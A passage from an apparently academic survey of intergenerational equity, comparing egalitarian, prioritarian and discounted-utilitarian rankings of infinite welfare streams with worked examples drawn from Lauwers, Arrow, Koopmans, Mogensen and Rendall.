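The same steps work for any Pigou–Dalton transfer. Given Strong Pareto, whoever accepts Hammond equity must accept Pigou–Dalton equity as well.

### One conflict, three answers

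The table starts from (1, 9, 3, 3, ...), then raises generation 1 and lowers generation 2. Strong Pareto and finite anonymity are assumed throughout.

| New levels | Gain and loss | Incremental equity | Pigou–Dalton equity | Hammond equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) | Gains 5, loses 3 | Better | Better | Better |
| (5, 5) | Gains 4, loses 4 | Equally good | Better | Better |
| (4, 4) | Gains 3, loses 5 | Worse | No verdict | Better |

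All three axioms favour the poorer generation when it gains more than the richer one loses. They differ when the richer generation loses at least as much as the poorer one gains. Incremental equity depends only on the amounts gained and lost, Hammond equity only on how well off the generations are, and Pigou–Dalton equity on both.

### Generalized Lorenz and leximin

Each of the egalitarian axioms leads to a ranking built like the utilitarian rule, with a different test for the first n generations.

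Under the generalized Lorenz criterion, stream x is at least as good as stream y if, for some n, no generation after n is worse off in x and, for every k up to n, the k lowest of the first n levels have at least as large a total in x as in y.

**Leximin** sorts the levels in the same way. Stream x is at least as good as y if, for some n, no generation after n is worse off in x, and the sorted lists are either identical or x is higher at the first place where they differ.

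**Theorem.** A social welfare relation satisfies Strong Pareto, finite anonymity and Pigou–Dalton equity if and only if the generalized Lorenz criterion is a subrelation of it. If Hammond equity replaces Pigou–Dalton equity, leximin takes the place of the generalized Lorenz criterion.

Bossert and colleagues proved both parts for complete rankings, in a paper they published in 2007, and Lauwers states them for incomplete ones.

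The Lorenz criterion compares the total held by the worst-off generation, then by the two worst off, and so on. It ranks one stream above another if none of its totals is lower and at least one is higher. The totals are 5 and 10 for (5, 5) and 1 and 10 for (1, 9), so (5, 5) ranks higher. The totals for (4, 4) are 4 and 8, the first higher than for (1, 9) and the second lower, so the criterion does not rank those two streams. Whenever one stream ranks above another, finitely many Pigou–Dalton transfers and swaps, together with gains for some generations, turn the worse stream into the better one.

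A chain of these steps that includes a gain or a transfer can never lead back to its starting point, so no stream is ranked better than itself. A gain raises the total, and neither transfers nor swaps lower it. If the chain has no gains, each transfer reduces the sum of the squared levels (from 82 to 50 when (1, 9) becomes (5, 5)), and swaps do not change that sum.

The proof for leximin holds the welfare of everyone after generation n fixed. This reduces the problem to ranking distributions of welfare among n people, and Hammond had already shown that only leximin satisfies his axiom, anonymity and Strong Pareto in that case. Strong Pareto then extends the result to cases where every later generation does at least as well under one option as under the other.

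### Lauwers's three plans

Lauwers uses three plans to show how much the rules differ. Plans A and B come from the earlier discussion of whether incremental equity assumes its conclusion, and Plan C is new.

| Plan | First 1,000 generations | Next 1,000 | Next 1,001 | Everyone later | Total of the first 3,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 900.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 900.5 |
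| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 900.5 |

The utilitarian rule ranks B and C equally and A last. Leximin ranks A first, then B, then C, because their worst-off generations have 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively.

The generalized Lorenz criterion ranks B above C because, in going from C to B, a thousand generations at 0.3 each give 0.1 to a generation at 0.1, and both end up at 0.2. The criterion cannot compare A with either of the others. Adding up welfare from the worst-off generation, A's running total is at least as high as B's until all 3,001 generations are included, when B's is higher by 0.2. If the stretch at 0.3 had ended one generation sooner, the totals would have tied and the criterion would have ranked A above B. A gain of 0.2 for one generation is therefore enough to prevent that ranking, although 2,000 generations are worse off in B. Pigou–Dalton equity provides guidance when the totals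 are equal, but very little on how much of the total to give up for equality.

### Inequality of goods and inequality of well-being

Utilitarians can explain the appeal of equality without giving up incremental equity. A poor generation usually gains more well-being from extra goods than a rich one, so counting gains in well-being equally already favours giving the goods to the poor generation.

Dubey and Laguzzi report a theorem that the economist Anthony Atkinson published in 1970. If social welfare is the sum of some function U of each person's income, it satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle for incomes exactly when U is increasing and concave, meaning that each additional unit of income adds less to U than the one before. A utilitarian can take U to be the well-being a person gets from an income. The utilitarian ranking then satisfies Pigou–Dalton equity for money and incremental equity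 for well-being, so a preference for moving money from rich to poor is no evidence against incremental equity.

The egalitarian can answer that the levels 1 and 9 already include all the well-being the two generations get from goods, and (5, 5) still looks better. The utilitarian explanation also fails when the worse-off generation is bad at turning goods into well-being. In the earlier example, a harsh climate halves the well-being one generation gets from any basket of goods, and total well-being is highest when that generation receives only a fifth of the goods. If the two generations share 100 units and c units would otherwise produce well-being of √c, the harsh-climate generation ends up at 2.2 and the other at 8.9.

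An equal division would leave the two generations at 3.5 and 7.1 instead of 2.2 and 8.9. The worse-off generation would gain about 1.3 units of well-being, and the other would lose about 1.9. Both sides can agree on everything about the case except whether 1.3 units for a generation at 2.2 can be worth more than 1.9 units for a generation at 8.9.

### Transformed utility

One can give more weight to benefits for worse-off generations without going as far as leximin. Blackorby and colleagues call the general form of this view generalized utilitarianism. It applies an increasing function g to each utility and adds up the results. If g is strictly concave, a unit of utility counts for less the better off its recipient is. Philosophers call this prioritarianism, because it gives priority to the worse off.

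With the square root as g, (1, 9) is as good as (4, 4), since 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. The rule therefore allows one generation to lose up to five units so that the other gains three. Other functions give different trade-offs. A logarithm makes (1, 9) as good as (3, 3), and g(u) = −1/u makes it as good as (1.8, 1.8).

This position applies incremental equity to transformed utility, g(u), and treats a fixed gain in g(u) as equally good whichever generation receives it. Kamaga and Kojima's transfer proof still works if we replace every utility with its transformed value, so Strong Pareto and the new axiom lead to the rule that compares sums of g(u) over the first n generations.

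The table shows what the square-root rule implies in three cases. The last row keeps plans A and B but varies the number of generations at 0.3 in A and 0.5 in B.

| Question | Ranking by totals | Square-root rule | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What equal level is as good as (1, 9)? | 5 | 4 | None: 1 is worse, anything above 1 is better |
| How much of the 100 units of goods goes to the harsh-climate generation? | 20 | 39 | 80 |
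| How many generations must gain 0.2 before B beats A? | 1,001 | 1,262 | No finite number is enough |

The square-root rule gives the harsh-climate generation more than the utilitarian rule does, but still less than half the goods. Giving priority to the worse off does not by itself guarantee them even an equal share.

Such rules face a difficulty raised in the earlier discussion of measurement, because their rankings can change when we only rewrite the utility numbers. Blackorby and colleagues prove that a sum of g(u) keeps the same ranking after a rewriting only if the rewriting multiplies everyone's g(u) by the same factor and adds a constant to each person's g(u). With square roots, multiplying all utilities by four keeps the ranking the same, because it doubles every square root. But adding five to all utilities turns (1, 9) and (4, 4), which tie, into (6, 14) and (9, 9), which score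 6.19 and 6. To use the rule, we must therefore be able to compare gains in √u between generations, which Blackorby and colleagues find hard to justify.

A prioritarian can answer that zero is not arbitrary if it marks a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. Adding five to everyone's utility then changes the facts, so there is no reason to expect the tie to remain. But the rule also has to cover lives below zero. Blackorby and colleagues discuss a family of rules that raise each utility above zero to some power r, raise the absolute value of each utility below zero to the same power, and subtract the second total, multiplied by a weight, from the first. With square roots and a weight of 1, (−1, −9) scores −4 and (−5, −5) scores −4.47, so the rule favours inequality among people whose lives are bad. Rules in this family never favour inequality only if r = 1 and units below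 zero get at least as much weight as units above it. Among generations above zero, these rules simply add up utilities, so (1, 9) ties with (5, 5) again.

Some functions outside the family do better. For example, g(u) = −e^(−u) favours equality at every level of utility, and adding five to everyone's utility doesn't change how it ranks outcomes. Doubling everyone's utility can change the ranking, however, so the function requires a meaningful unit of utility.

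People can also disagree about the size of a gain. A prioritarian who adds up √u and a utilitarian who believes that √u is the correct measure of well-being rank every pair of streams the same way. The prioritarian thinks that going from 4 to 9 is a bigger gain than going from 1 to 4 but matters equally, while the utilitarian thinks the two gains are the same size. Unless we can measure gains independently of how much we think they matter, the two views differ only in how they describe the same ranking.

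### What the egalitarian rankings give up

Leximin has the most obvious cost. Hammond equity concerns only one gain and one loss, but repeated use makes a small gain for one generation outweigh large losses for many. Start with (1, 9, 9, 9), with everyone later at 9:

1. Raise generation 1 to 1.3 and lower generation 2 to 5. The gap between them narrows, so the stream improves.
2. Raise generation 1 to 1.6 and lower generation 3 to 5.
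3. Raise generation 1 to 1.9 and lower generation 4 to 5.

The result, (1.9, 5, 5, 5), is better than (1, 9, 9, 9), although one generation gained less than a unit and three lost four each. Dividing the gain into a million parts would justify a million such losses. Leximin cannot make an exception for very large losses because it compares only levels and ignores the size of a loss. The version for infinite streams does not justify such losses to infinitely many generations, since it leaves (1.9, 5, 5, 5, ...) and (1, 9, 9, 9, ...) unranked. The first stream fails the test because, for every n, the generations after n are worse off in it. The second fails because its worst-off generation has 1 instead of 1.9.

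Infinitely many simultaneous gap-narrowing changes are no easier for egalitarians to handle than infinitely many transfers are for utilitarians. Dubey and Laguzzi show that no relation can count all such changes as improvements if utility can take any value between 0 and 1. The problem is easiest to see when utility is unbounded. Suppose there is one generation at every whole-number utility level, positive and negative.

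1. Every generation at an even number gains 0.2, and every generation at an odd number loses 0.2. Pair each even generation with the odd one just above it. Every gap narrows, so the stream should improve.
2. Now reverse the change. Pair each odd generation with the even one just above it. Again every gap narrows, so the stream should improve again.

The changes restore the original stream, which cannot be better than itself. Each change also transfers exactly 0.2 within each pair, so a version of Pigou–Dalton equity that allows infinitely many transfers fails in the same way.

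Completing an egalitarian ranking also has a drawback. Asheim and Zuber (2012) obtain a complete leximin in *A complete and strongly anonymous leximin relation on infinite streams* by ignoring generations at infinite rank. In (1, 9, 3, 3, ...), generation 2 has infinite rank because infinitely many generations are worse off. Raising it from 9 to 1,000 therefore makes no difference to the ranking, which violates Strong Pareto.

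Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders*, keep Strong Pareto and give up equal treatment instead. Their complete ranking satisfies Hammond equity and can be described explicitly when the possible levels are, for example, 0, 1, 2 and so on. To compare two streams, we look for the earliest generation that is at 0 in one stream and above 0 in the other, and choose the stream in which it is above 0. If the same generations are at 0 in both, we repeat the test for level 1 or below, then 2 or below, and so on. The ranking puts (1, 0, 5, 5, ...) above (0, 1, 5, 5, ...), so it favors the earlier of two equally poor generations. If levels can fall forever, as in 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., nobody can explicitly describe a complete ranking that strictly prefers narrower gaps, as Hammond equity does, and never ranks a stream lower when no generation is worse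 off in it.

Numerical scores are even harder to reconcile with Pigou–Dalton equity. Alcantud (2013), in *The impossibility of social evaluations of infinite streams with strict inequality aversion*, proved that no score can satisfy both this condition and monotonicity, which requires that a stream never score lower than another if no generation is worse off in it. The proof needs only four levels, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Like Basu and Mitra's proof, it assigns a different fraction between 0 and 1 to each generation, here from the third onwards, and uses every fraction. For any real number r between 0 and 1, it then puts each of these generations at 1 if its fraction is below r and at 0 otherwise.

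1. Let x(r) be the stream with these levels after the opening (3, 1), and y(r) the stream with the same levels after the opening (2, 2). One unit has moved from generation 1 to generation 2, so y(r) has a higher score, and there is a gap between the scores.
2. Take a larger number s and a generation k whose fraction lies between r and s. It is at 1 in x(s) and at 0 in y(r). Let z be x(s) with k's unit given to generation 2, so that z opens with (3, 2) and k is at 0. Giving the unit back is a Pigou–Dalton transfer, so x(s) scores higher than z.
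3. No generation is worse off in z than in y(r). By monotonicity z scores at least as high, so x(s) scores higher than y(r).
4. The gap for s therefore lies entirely above the gap for r, and again there are too few fractions to fill all the gaps.

Alcantud extends the result to a milder condition, altruistic equity, which favours the poorer generation only when its gain exceeds the richer one's loss. The contradiction then arises with utility levels such as 0, 4, 6 and 7. Incremental equity and Strong Pareto together imply altruistic equity, so the result also applies to utilitarians who keep Strong Pareto.

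If utilities have a lowest and a highest possible level, utilitarians who require only monotonicity can use the long-run-average score described earlier, which satisfies monotonicity and does not change when utility is transferred between two generations. Egalitarians who accept Pigou–Dalton equity cannot use a real-valued score, because every transfer from a richer generation to a poorer one must raise it, and this requires too many strict improvements to represent with real numbers.

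Replacing Strong Pareto with weak Pareto does not help either side. Alcantud (2010), in *Inequality averse criteria for evaluating infinite utility streams*, shows that with utilities between 0 and 1, no score satisfies both weak Pareto and either Pigou–Dalton equity or the weaker version of Hammond equity. Finite anonymity, which incremental equity implies, conflicts with weak Pareto in the same way. The weaker version of Hammond equity does allow a score if the score only has to rise when every generation gains at least some fixed amount. Dubey and Laguzzi's example is the lowest level to which a stream keeps returning, but that score is 3 for both (1, 9, 3, 3, ...) and (5, 5, 3, 3, ...), so it cannot express the preference behind the objection.

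## Objections from time preference and from sacrifice

The objection from inequality depends only on how well off generations are, but other critics think it matters when a generation lives. Economists who discount give later well-being less weight as a general rule. Some critics could accept equal weights if these did not require such large sacrifices from the first generation, and others think that each generation may favour itself and its children.

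### Koopmans's postulates

In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) derived impatience, rather than assuming it, for broad classes of consumption plans from simple postulates about how to rank endless streams. Jonsson and Voorneveld call a ranking impatient if swapping two utilities so that the larger comes earlier makes a stream better. No ranking that satisfies finite anonymity can be impatient in this sense, so no ranking that satisfies incremental equity can be either.

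Lauwers sets out a version from 1972, with five postulates for a complete ranking of streams whose entries stay within some bounds:

- *Continuity.* The ranking does not jump as the largest difference between two streams shrinks to zero.
- *Sensitivity.* At least one pair of streams that differ only in the first generation are not equally good.
- *Independence.* How we rank levels for generation 1, for the first two generations, or for everyone after generation 1 does not depend on what the other generations get.
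- *Stationarity.* Dropping a first generation that two streams share does not change their ranking.
- *Monotonicity.* If no generation has less in x than in y, x is at least as good as y.

Every complete ranking that satisfies all five orders the streams by the value

D(x) = (1 − α)[u(x₁) + αu(x₂) + α²u(x₃) + ...]

Here xₜ is the consumption of generation t, u is a continuous function that never decreases, and α is a number strictly between 0 and 1. The factor 1 − α makes the weights add up to 1. This is discounted utilitarianism, under which each generation counts α times as much as the one before.

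A simplified case shows where the constant α comes from. Suppose we can add utilities, and one unit for generation 1 is exactly as good as m units for generation 2. By stationarity, this still holds one generation later if we add a new generation with utility 0 to the front of both streams, so one unit for generation 2 is as good as m units for generation 3. One unit for generation 1 is therefore as good as m² units for generation 3, m³ units for generation 4, and so on. The discount factor α is 1/m. Under incremental equity, m is 1.

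Stationarity determines the pattern of the weights but not the value of m. Continuity and sensitivity together exclude m = 1, by the earlier argument that splits one unit into ever smaller equal shares. That argument used Strong Pareto, but sensitivity is enough. Sensitivity guarantees two streams that differ only in generation 1, one better than the other, and we can split the difference between them in the same way.

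Continuity is the postulate that rules out incremental equity. Sensitivity does not, because it only requires that the first generation sometimes make a difference, and Strong Pareto implies it. The utilitarian rule satisfies the other four postulates, although it is incomplete. With the axiom of choice, we can also build a complete ranking that satisfies those four and incremental equity, by fixing in advance which discount factors close to 1 decide each comparison. So Koopmans's theorem gives a reason to discount only to someone who already has a reason to want continuity when the distance between two streams is measured by the largest difference for any one generation.

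### How much the weights matter

The postulates do not determine α or u. Lauwers reproduces a table by Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber that shows, for two annual discount rates, the return that would justify investing one dollar today.

| Years until the return | At 1.4 per cent | At 2.7 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.00 | 3.79 |
| 100 | 4.02 | 14.36 |
| 200 | 16.13 | 206.11 |
| 1,000 | About 1.1 million | About 372 billion |

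If these rates applied to well-being, one unit for people today would count as much as about 16 units for people 200 years from now at the lower rate, and about 206 at the higher one. Because of this small difference in rates, an investment would have to produce almost thirteen times as much benefit in 200 years to be justified at the higher rate.

The forest example from the start shows how such weights affect a choice. Suppose people wait for n periods at 0.1, cut at full capacity for n periods at 1, and then have nothing. Write q for αⁿ, the weight of the period in which the cutting starts. The discounted value of the plan is (1 − q)(0.1 + q), which peaks at 0.3025 when q is 0.45. Keeping the forest for ever has a value of 0.25. At 1.4 per cent a year, people would therefore do best to wait 57 years, cut for 57 years and leave no forest to anyone later. A lower discount rate only postpones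 the cutting, because at any rate some waiting time brings q close to 0.45.

Economists mostly discount goods, however, and this need not conflict with incremental equity. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, uses the standard formula:

rate of discount = ρ + θg

The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and θ is the percentage by which the value of an extra unit of consumption falls when people become 1 per cent richer. The term θg therefore discounts goods because richer people get less well-being from extra goods. A supporter of incremental equity can accept this discount. Only ρ, the rate of pure time preference, gives a unit of well-being less weight because of its date.

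The same discount rate can thus result from very different ethical views. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on climate change, used a rate of about 1.4 per cent and assumed that consumption would grow by 1.3 per cent a year. That growth makes people about 13 times as rich after 200 years. If θ is 1, a dollar is then worth a thirteenth as much to them as to us, so growth explains nearly all of the 16 dollars in the table. The remaining 0.1 per cent, the review's allowance for the risk of human extinction, explains only a factor of 1.2. Mogensen (2019) reports in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* that the economist William Nordhaus, who criticised the review, set ρ at 1.5 per cent. That rate alone makes one unit of well-being today count as much as about 20 units in 200 years, which contradicts incremental equity.

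Even the discount for growth is easy to overstate. Rendall (2019), in *Discounting, Climate Change, and the Ecological Fallacy*, objects to treating all future people as rich because they will be rich on average. Suppose that consumption is 100 today, and that in 200 years there is a 99 per cent chance it will be 1,300 and a 1 per cent chance that a catastrophe will have reduced it to 10. With θ at 1, an extra unit of goods is worth 100/1,300 of its value today in the first case and ten times its value today in the second. The expected value is 0.076 + 0.1, or about 0.18. Using the average consumption of 1,287 gives 0.08, less than half as much, because more than half of the expected value comes from the unlikely case where people are poor.

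### Any loss for a small enough gain

Suppose that generation 1 can choose between these streams:

- (1, 1, 1, 1, ...)
- (0, 1.001, 1.001, 1.001, ...)

Incremental equity implies that generation 1 can give 0.001 to each of the next 1,000 generations without making the first stream better or worse. In the second stream, every generation after those also gains 0.001, so by Strong Pareto that stream is better, just as (0.001, 0.001, 0.001, ...) was better than (1, 0, 0, ...).

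The same reasoning applies to any other loss, because some finite number of later generations is enough to outweigh it, however large the loss and however small the gain to each generation. If generation 1 loses 50 units and every later generation gains a millionth of a unit, 50 million transfers cancel the loss, and the gains to all generations after that are a net benefit. In the first example, 1,002 generations are enough to make the second stream better, so the future does not have to be endless.

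Rendall describes a similar case with which Nordhaus meant to discredit the Stern Review. In it, a "wrinkle" in the climate reduces consumption per person from $130,000 to $129,870 a year, starting two centuries from now and lasting for ever. By Nordhaus's calculation, the review's assumptions would justify cutting consumption today from $10,000 to $4,400 for one year to prevent the wrinkle.

Discounting well-being limits the sacrifice. If generations last 25 years and well-being itself is discounted at 1.4 per cent a year, each generation counts about 0.71 times as much as the one before, and all later generations together count 2.4 times as much as the first. If all later generations gain equally, a loss of one unit for generation 1 is worthwhile only if each of them gains at least 0.42 units.

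But discounting permits later sacrifices that equal weights forbid. Suppose we could give 0.001 to each of the first 17 generations by taking the whole unit from generation 18, 425 years from now. Under incremental equity this change is clearly worse, because it loses a unit to gain 0.017. At the discount rate just used, the early gains have a weighted total of 0.0034 and the loss has a weight of 0.0027, so the change counts as an improvement. Discounting therefore protects only the early generations from giving up everything for trivial gains to others.

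The limit also depends on how many people will live. Rendall changes Nordhaus's example by supposing that humans will have shrunk to five inches tall by 2200, so that the earth can support far more of them. At Nordhaus's preferred rate of 4 per cent, $130 in two hundred years is worth about five cents today. Once the future population is about 110,000 times as large as ours, even a single payment of $130 to each person justifies the cut in today's consumption.

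Giving priority to the worse off helps only a little. Under the square-root rule, the fall from 1 to 0 lowers transformed utility by one unit, and each rise from 1 to 1.001 adds about 0.0005. The sacrifice is then worthwhile after 2,001 later generations instead of 1,000. The version of leximin for endless streams doesn't rule out the sacrifice either, since it leaves the streams with and without it unranked. The worst-off generation does better without the sacrifice, but infinitely many generations do better with it.

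The view that everyone should have enough, with absolute priority for bringing people up to that level, does forbid the sacrifice. Rendall objects that some illnesses are so costly to treat, or to find a cure for, that a society with this priority would spend on them until everyone else had only just enough. The priority is also incompatible with incremental equity, since a unit that lifts one generation up to the threshold would outweigh any number of units received above it.

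### Saving two thirds of income

Arrow used the problem of sacrifice to argue for pure time preference. He first imagines an economy with a constant output of goods that nobody can store. Only the first generation can invest, and each unit it invests yields a small return in every later period, forever. The first generation's loss of utility is finite, and infinitely many generations gain. So if every generation's utility counts equally, a larger investment is always better than a smaller one, up to the point where the first generation has almost nothing left.

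One could complain that no real investment is open to only one generation. Arrow thinks a ranking should give sensible answers even for unrealistic choices, but he also lets every generation invest on the same terms. In this second model, output is proportional to capital, and utility has the form

U(c) = −1/((θ − 1)cᶿ⁻¹), with θ greater than 1

Utility rises with consumption but never reaches zero. Ramsey had already worked out the best plan for such an economy, and his reasoning is short. Suppose that a nation stops saving for one year. It gains the amount it would have saved, S, times the value of an extra unit of consumption, 1/cᶿ. But it reaches every later stage of its growth a year late, and so spends one more year short of the ceiling by 1/((θ − 1)cᶿ⁻¹). On the best plan the gain equals the loss:

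S/cᶿ = 1/((θ − 1)cᶿ⁻¹), so S = c/(θ − 1)

Income is S + c, so the nation saves a share 1/θ of it, whatever the return on capital. Arrow puts θ at 1.5 or less, so people must save at least two thirds of their income. He calls this an "incredible and unacceptable strain" on the present generation. Ramsey also remarked that the saving rate was far above what anyone would normally suggest. Arrow concludes that we must accept a positive rate of pure time preference, and very tentatively suggests 1 per cent.

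That rate does not do what he wants. With pure time preference, the best savings rate in the same model is (1/θ)(1 − ρ/r), where r is the return on capital. If θ is 1.5 and r is 5 per cent, a ρ of 1 per cent lowers the savings rate from 67 per cent to 53 per cent. Lowering it to 20 per cent would require a ρ of 3.5 per cent, at which one unit of well-being today counts as much as roughly 970 units 200 years from now. Few people who find a 67 per cent savings rate absurd would find that ratio easier to accept.

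Other changes to the model lower the savings rate without giving up incremental equity. If θ is 3, people save a third of their income, because extra goods add much less to the well-being of their richer successors. Technical progress can have a similar effect by making later generations rich without our help. These changes affect which streams are possible but don't determine which of those streams is best.

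Koopmans defended discounting with a milder version of the argument. In his Nobel lecture he said that impatience only denies distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption, which would have required too great a sacrifice from the present. He called this "perhaps a pity, but not a sin." Lauwers answers that this assumes consumption never falls. If consumption later declines, discounting may become a serious wrong, because it no longer merely withholds an extra benefit from people who are better off than we are.

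### Favouring one's own generation

Objecting to sacrifice does not commit anyone to pure time preference. John Rawls, a well-known critic of utilitarianism, saw no grounds for discounting future well-being because of pure time preference. Arrow was uneasy with his own conclusion because he thought moral judgements should not distinguish between people merely by when they live. In the last part of his lecture he therefore tries another approach, in which each generation knows that all generations matter equally but need not sacrifice itself completely to that principle. It may give its own well-being extra weight while treating all later generations alike.

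Arrow points to a questionnaire study by Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney, in which people gave only slightly more weight to returns a hundred years away than to returns two hundred years away. A constant discount rate would give the two very different weights.

When every generation favours itself, however, the result can look like discounting. Arrow takes this point from a 1968 paper by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak. Suppose, for example, that capital triples between one generation and the next, that utility is −1/c, where c is consumption, and that each generation gives every later generation half the weight it gives itself. The first generation has 100 units of capital and expects each later generation to consume half of what it inherits.

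1. If the first generation leaves b units, the next inherits 3b and consumes 1.5b. Consumption then grows by half in each generation.
2. The utilities of all later generations add up to −(1/1.5b)(1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + ...), which is −2/b. At half weight this is −1/b.
3. The first generation's own utility is −1/(100 − b). The sum of the two is highest when b is 50.

Every generation therefore consumes half, as expected. A planner who gave each generation three quarters of the weight of the one before would choose the same path, while a planner who gave all generations equal weight would have each leave about 58 per cent instead of 50. Savings in this economy thus match those chosen by the first planner, even though nobody in it cares less about generation 50 than about generation 10. Observed savings are therefore poor evidence that people reject incremental equity when their own interests are not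 at stake.

Partiality towards descendants is a different reason to discount. We may care more about our children than about our grandchildren, and more about our grandchildren than about theirs. Mogensen calls this discounting for kinship and defends it against the philosopher Derek Parfit. But one of Parfit's points still holds and limits the discount. Kinship adds to what we owe anyone at all, so our distant descendants should never count for less than strangers alive today. A rate of 1.5 per cent a year makes a person 500 years from now count 1/1,710 as much as one of us. To justify that by kinship, we would have to prefer a gain for one of our own to the same gain for each of 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen considers this excessive and suggests that the weight should never fall below about 1/500.

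A discount that levels off makes plans unstable. Suppose each generation gives a weight of 1 to itself, 1/2 to its children and 1/3 to its grandchildren, and generation 2 could give up 1 unit so that generation 3 gains 1.8. Generation 1 favours the exchange because its weighted loss is 0.5 and its weighted gain is 0.6. Generation 2 opposes it because it loses 1 and gains 0.9. Mogensen replies that inconsistency is a fault within one person's outlook, whereas successive generations are different people with different loyalties.

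Another difficulty is that kinship gives us no reason to favor present strangers over future ones. When people in rich countries choose between helping the poor abroad today and protecting the poor abroad from later climate change, neither group is closer to them. Mogensen responds by taking the standpoint of everyone alive today together, whose children make up the whole next generation. It is less clear what it means for all of humanity to have a reason that no individual has, and Mogensen leaves several questions about this open.

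Neither kind of partiality removes the large sacrifices. If the first generation counts later ones half as much as itself, their gains of 0.001 each outweigh its loss of one unit after 2,000 generations instead of 1,000. If the weight never falls below 1/500, it takes at most 500,000 generations. Mogensen accepts that concern for very large future populations could still dominate our decisions.

### Better outcomes and duties

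A supporter of incremental equity can answer that the axiom concerns which outcome is better, and that a generation might not be obliged to bring about the best one. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that people may give their own interests extra weight in deciding what to do, even if someone impartial would choose otherwise. This permission also works by weighting, so enough beneficiaries will always outweigh it. Rendall proposes a stronger permission, which is absolute but narrow in scope.

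In Rendall's example, a health service can either spare Bill a year of severe pain or treat the day-long migraines of ten million people. Treating the migraines would be best, but a computer error gives the treatment to Bill, and he realises the mistake. Rendall thinks Bill need not report it, however many people have migraines, but would have to if the same resources could instead save ten million lives. His explanation is that giving up the treatment would leave Bill far worse off than everyone he helps in the migraine case, but not in the case where he saves lives.

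This fits the case of the small gains well, since generation 1 may refuse to fall to 0 so that people who would have had 1 anyway could have 1.001. The permission would not cover a choice between (1, 0.2, 0.2, ...) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.3, ...). Here generation 1 remains the best off even after giving up half of what it has, so it cannot refuse on the ground that the others are comfortable. Many of the choices about climate catastrophe that concern Rendall are of this second kind.

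The reply works less well when the loss falls on someone other than the chooser. Suppose that generation 1 can either leave everyone at 1 or choose (1, 0, 1.001, 1.001, ...), in which generation 2 loses everything. Generation 1 gives up nothing, so it cannot appeal to a right to protect itself. Incremental equity and Strong Pareto rank the second stream higher, by the same 1,000 transfers as before. Partiality towards its children gives generation 1 some reason to refuse, but that reason would be weak if the loss fell on generation 40 instead. Rendall himself accepts that a government may impose a heavy loss on one person if the gains to many others are large enough, even after giving that person's burden extra weight. The gains are always large enough to meet this condition in an endless future.

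The distinction between outcomes and duties answers the objection that the axiom demands too much of people. But someone could still judge, from no generation's point of view, that (1, 0, 1.001, 1.001, ...) is worse than (1, 1, 1, ...). That person has to reject either Strong Pareto or one of the transfers.

### The chance that a generation never exists

People also give later benefits less weight because later generations may never exist. Sidgwick argued for equal concern across generations but made an exception for this uncertainty. The Stern Review discounts future welfare by 0.1 per cent a year for the same reason, which implies a chance of about 90 per cent that humanity survives the next century.

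Suppose that each generation has a 99 per cent chance of being followed by another. The probability that generation 50 will exist is then 0.99⁴⁹, or about 61 per cent. We can give one unit to generation 1, or arrange for one unit to reach generation 50 if it exists.

- If the future lasts for at least 50 generations, the two plans differ only in who gets the unit. By incremental equity they are equally good.
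- If it ends sooner, nobody receives the second unit. Generation 1 is better off under the first plan and nobody is worse off, so the first plan is better by Strong Pareto.

The first plan is never worse and may be better, so we should choose it. If we rank the plans by expected total utility, the second becomes equally good when the promised benefit rises to 1/0.61, or about 1.64 units. A unit of benefit to the fiftieth generation still counts fully in every future in which that generation lives. The ratio reflects only the risk of extinction, so it would return to 1 if we learned that extinction was impossible, whereas a pure time preference would remain.

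A later benefit can also be more probable than an earlier one. If one sea wall has a 50 per cent chance of protecting generation 3 and another has a 90 per cent chance of protecting generation 4, and both generations are sure to exist, the later benefit has the higher expected value. A constant discount rate is a convenient summary only when the probability of a benefit falls steadily with time. It is also unsuitable for policies that change the risk of extinction, because they alter the probabilities on which the rate is based.

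Extinction risk limits how much a generation should sacrifice for later ones, even when all generations have equal weight. With a 1 per cent risk in each generation, the expected number of later generations is 99. Choosing (0, 1.001, 1.001, ...) over (1, 1, 1, ...) means a certain loss of one unit for an expected gain of 99 × 0.001, or about 0.1, so the sacrifice is not worthwhile. At the Stern Review's extinction rate and with generations of 25 years, the expected number is about 40, and every later generation would have to gain at least 0.025 to justify the loss.

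This protection depends on how sure we are of the risk. If the risk per generation were known to be one in 2,000, the expected gain would be almost 2 units and the sacrifice would be worthwhile again. If the risk is unknown, the expected number of generations can be infinite, as in Ord's calculation. Any gain to all later generations, however small, then has a greater expected value than any loss to the first.
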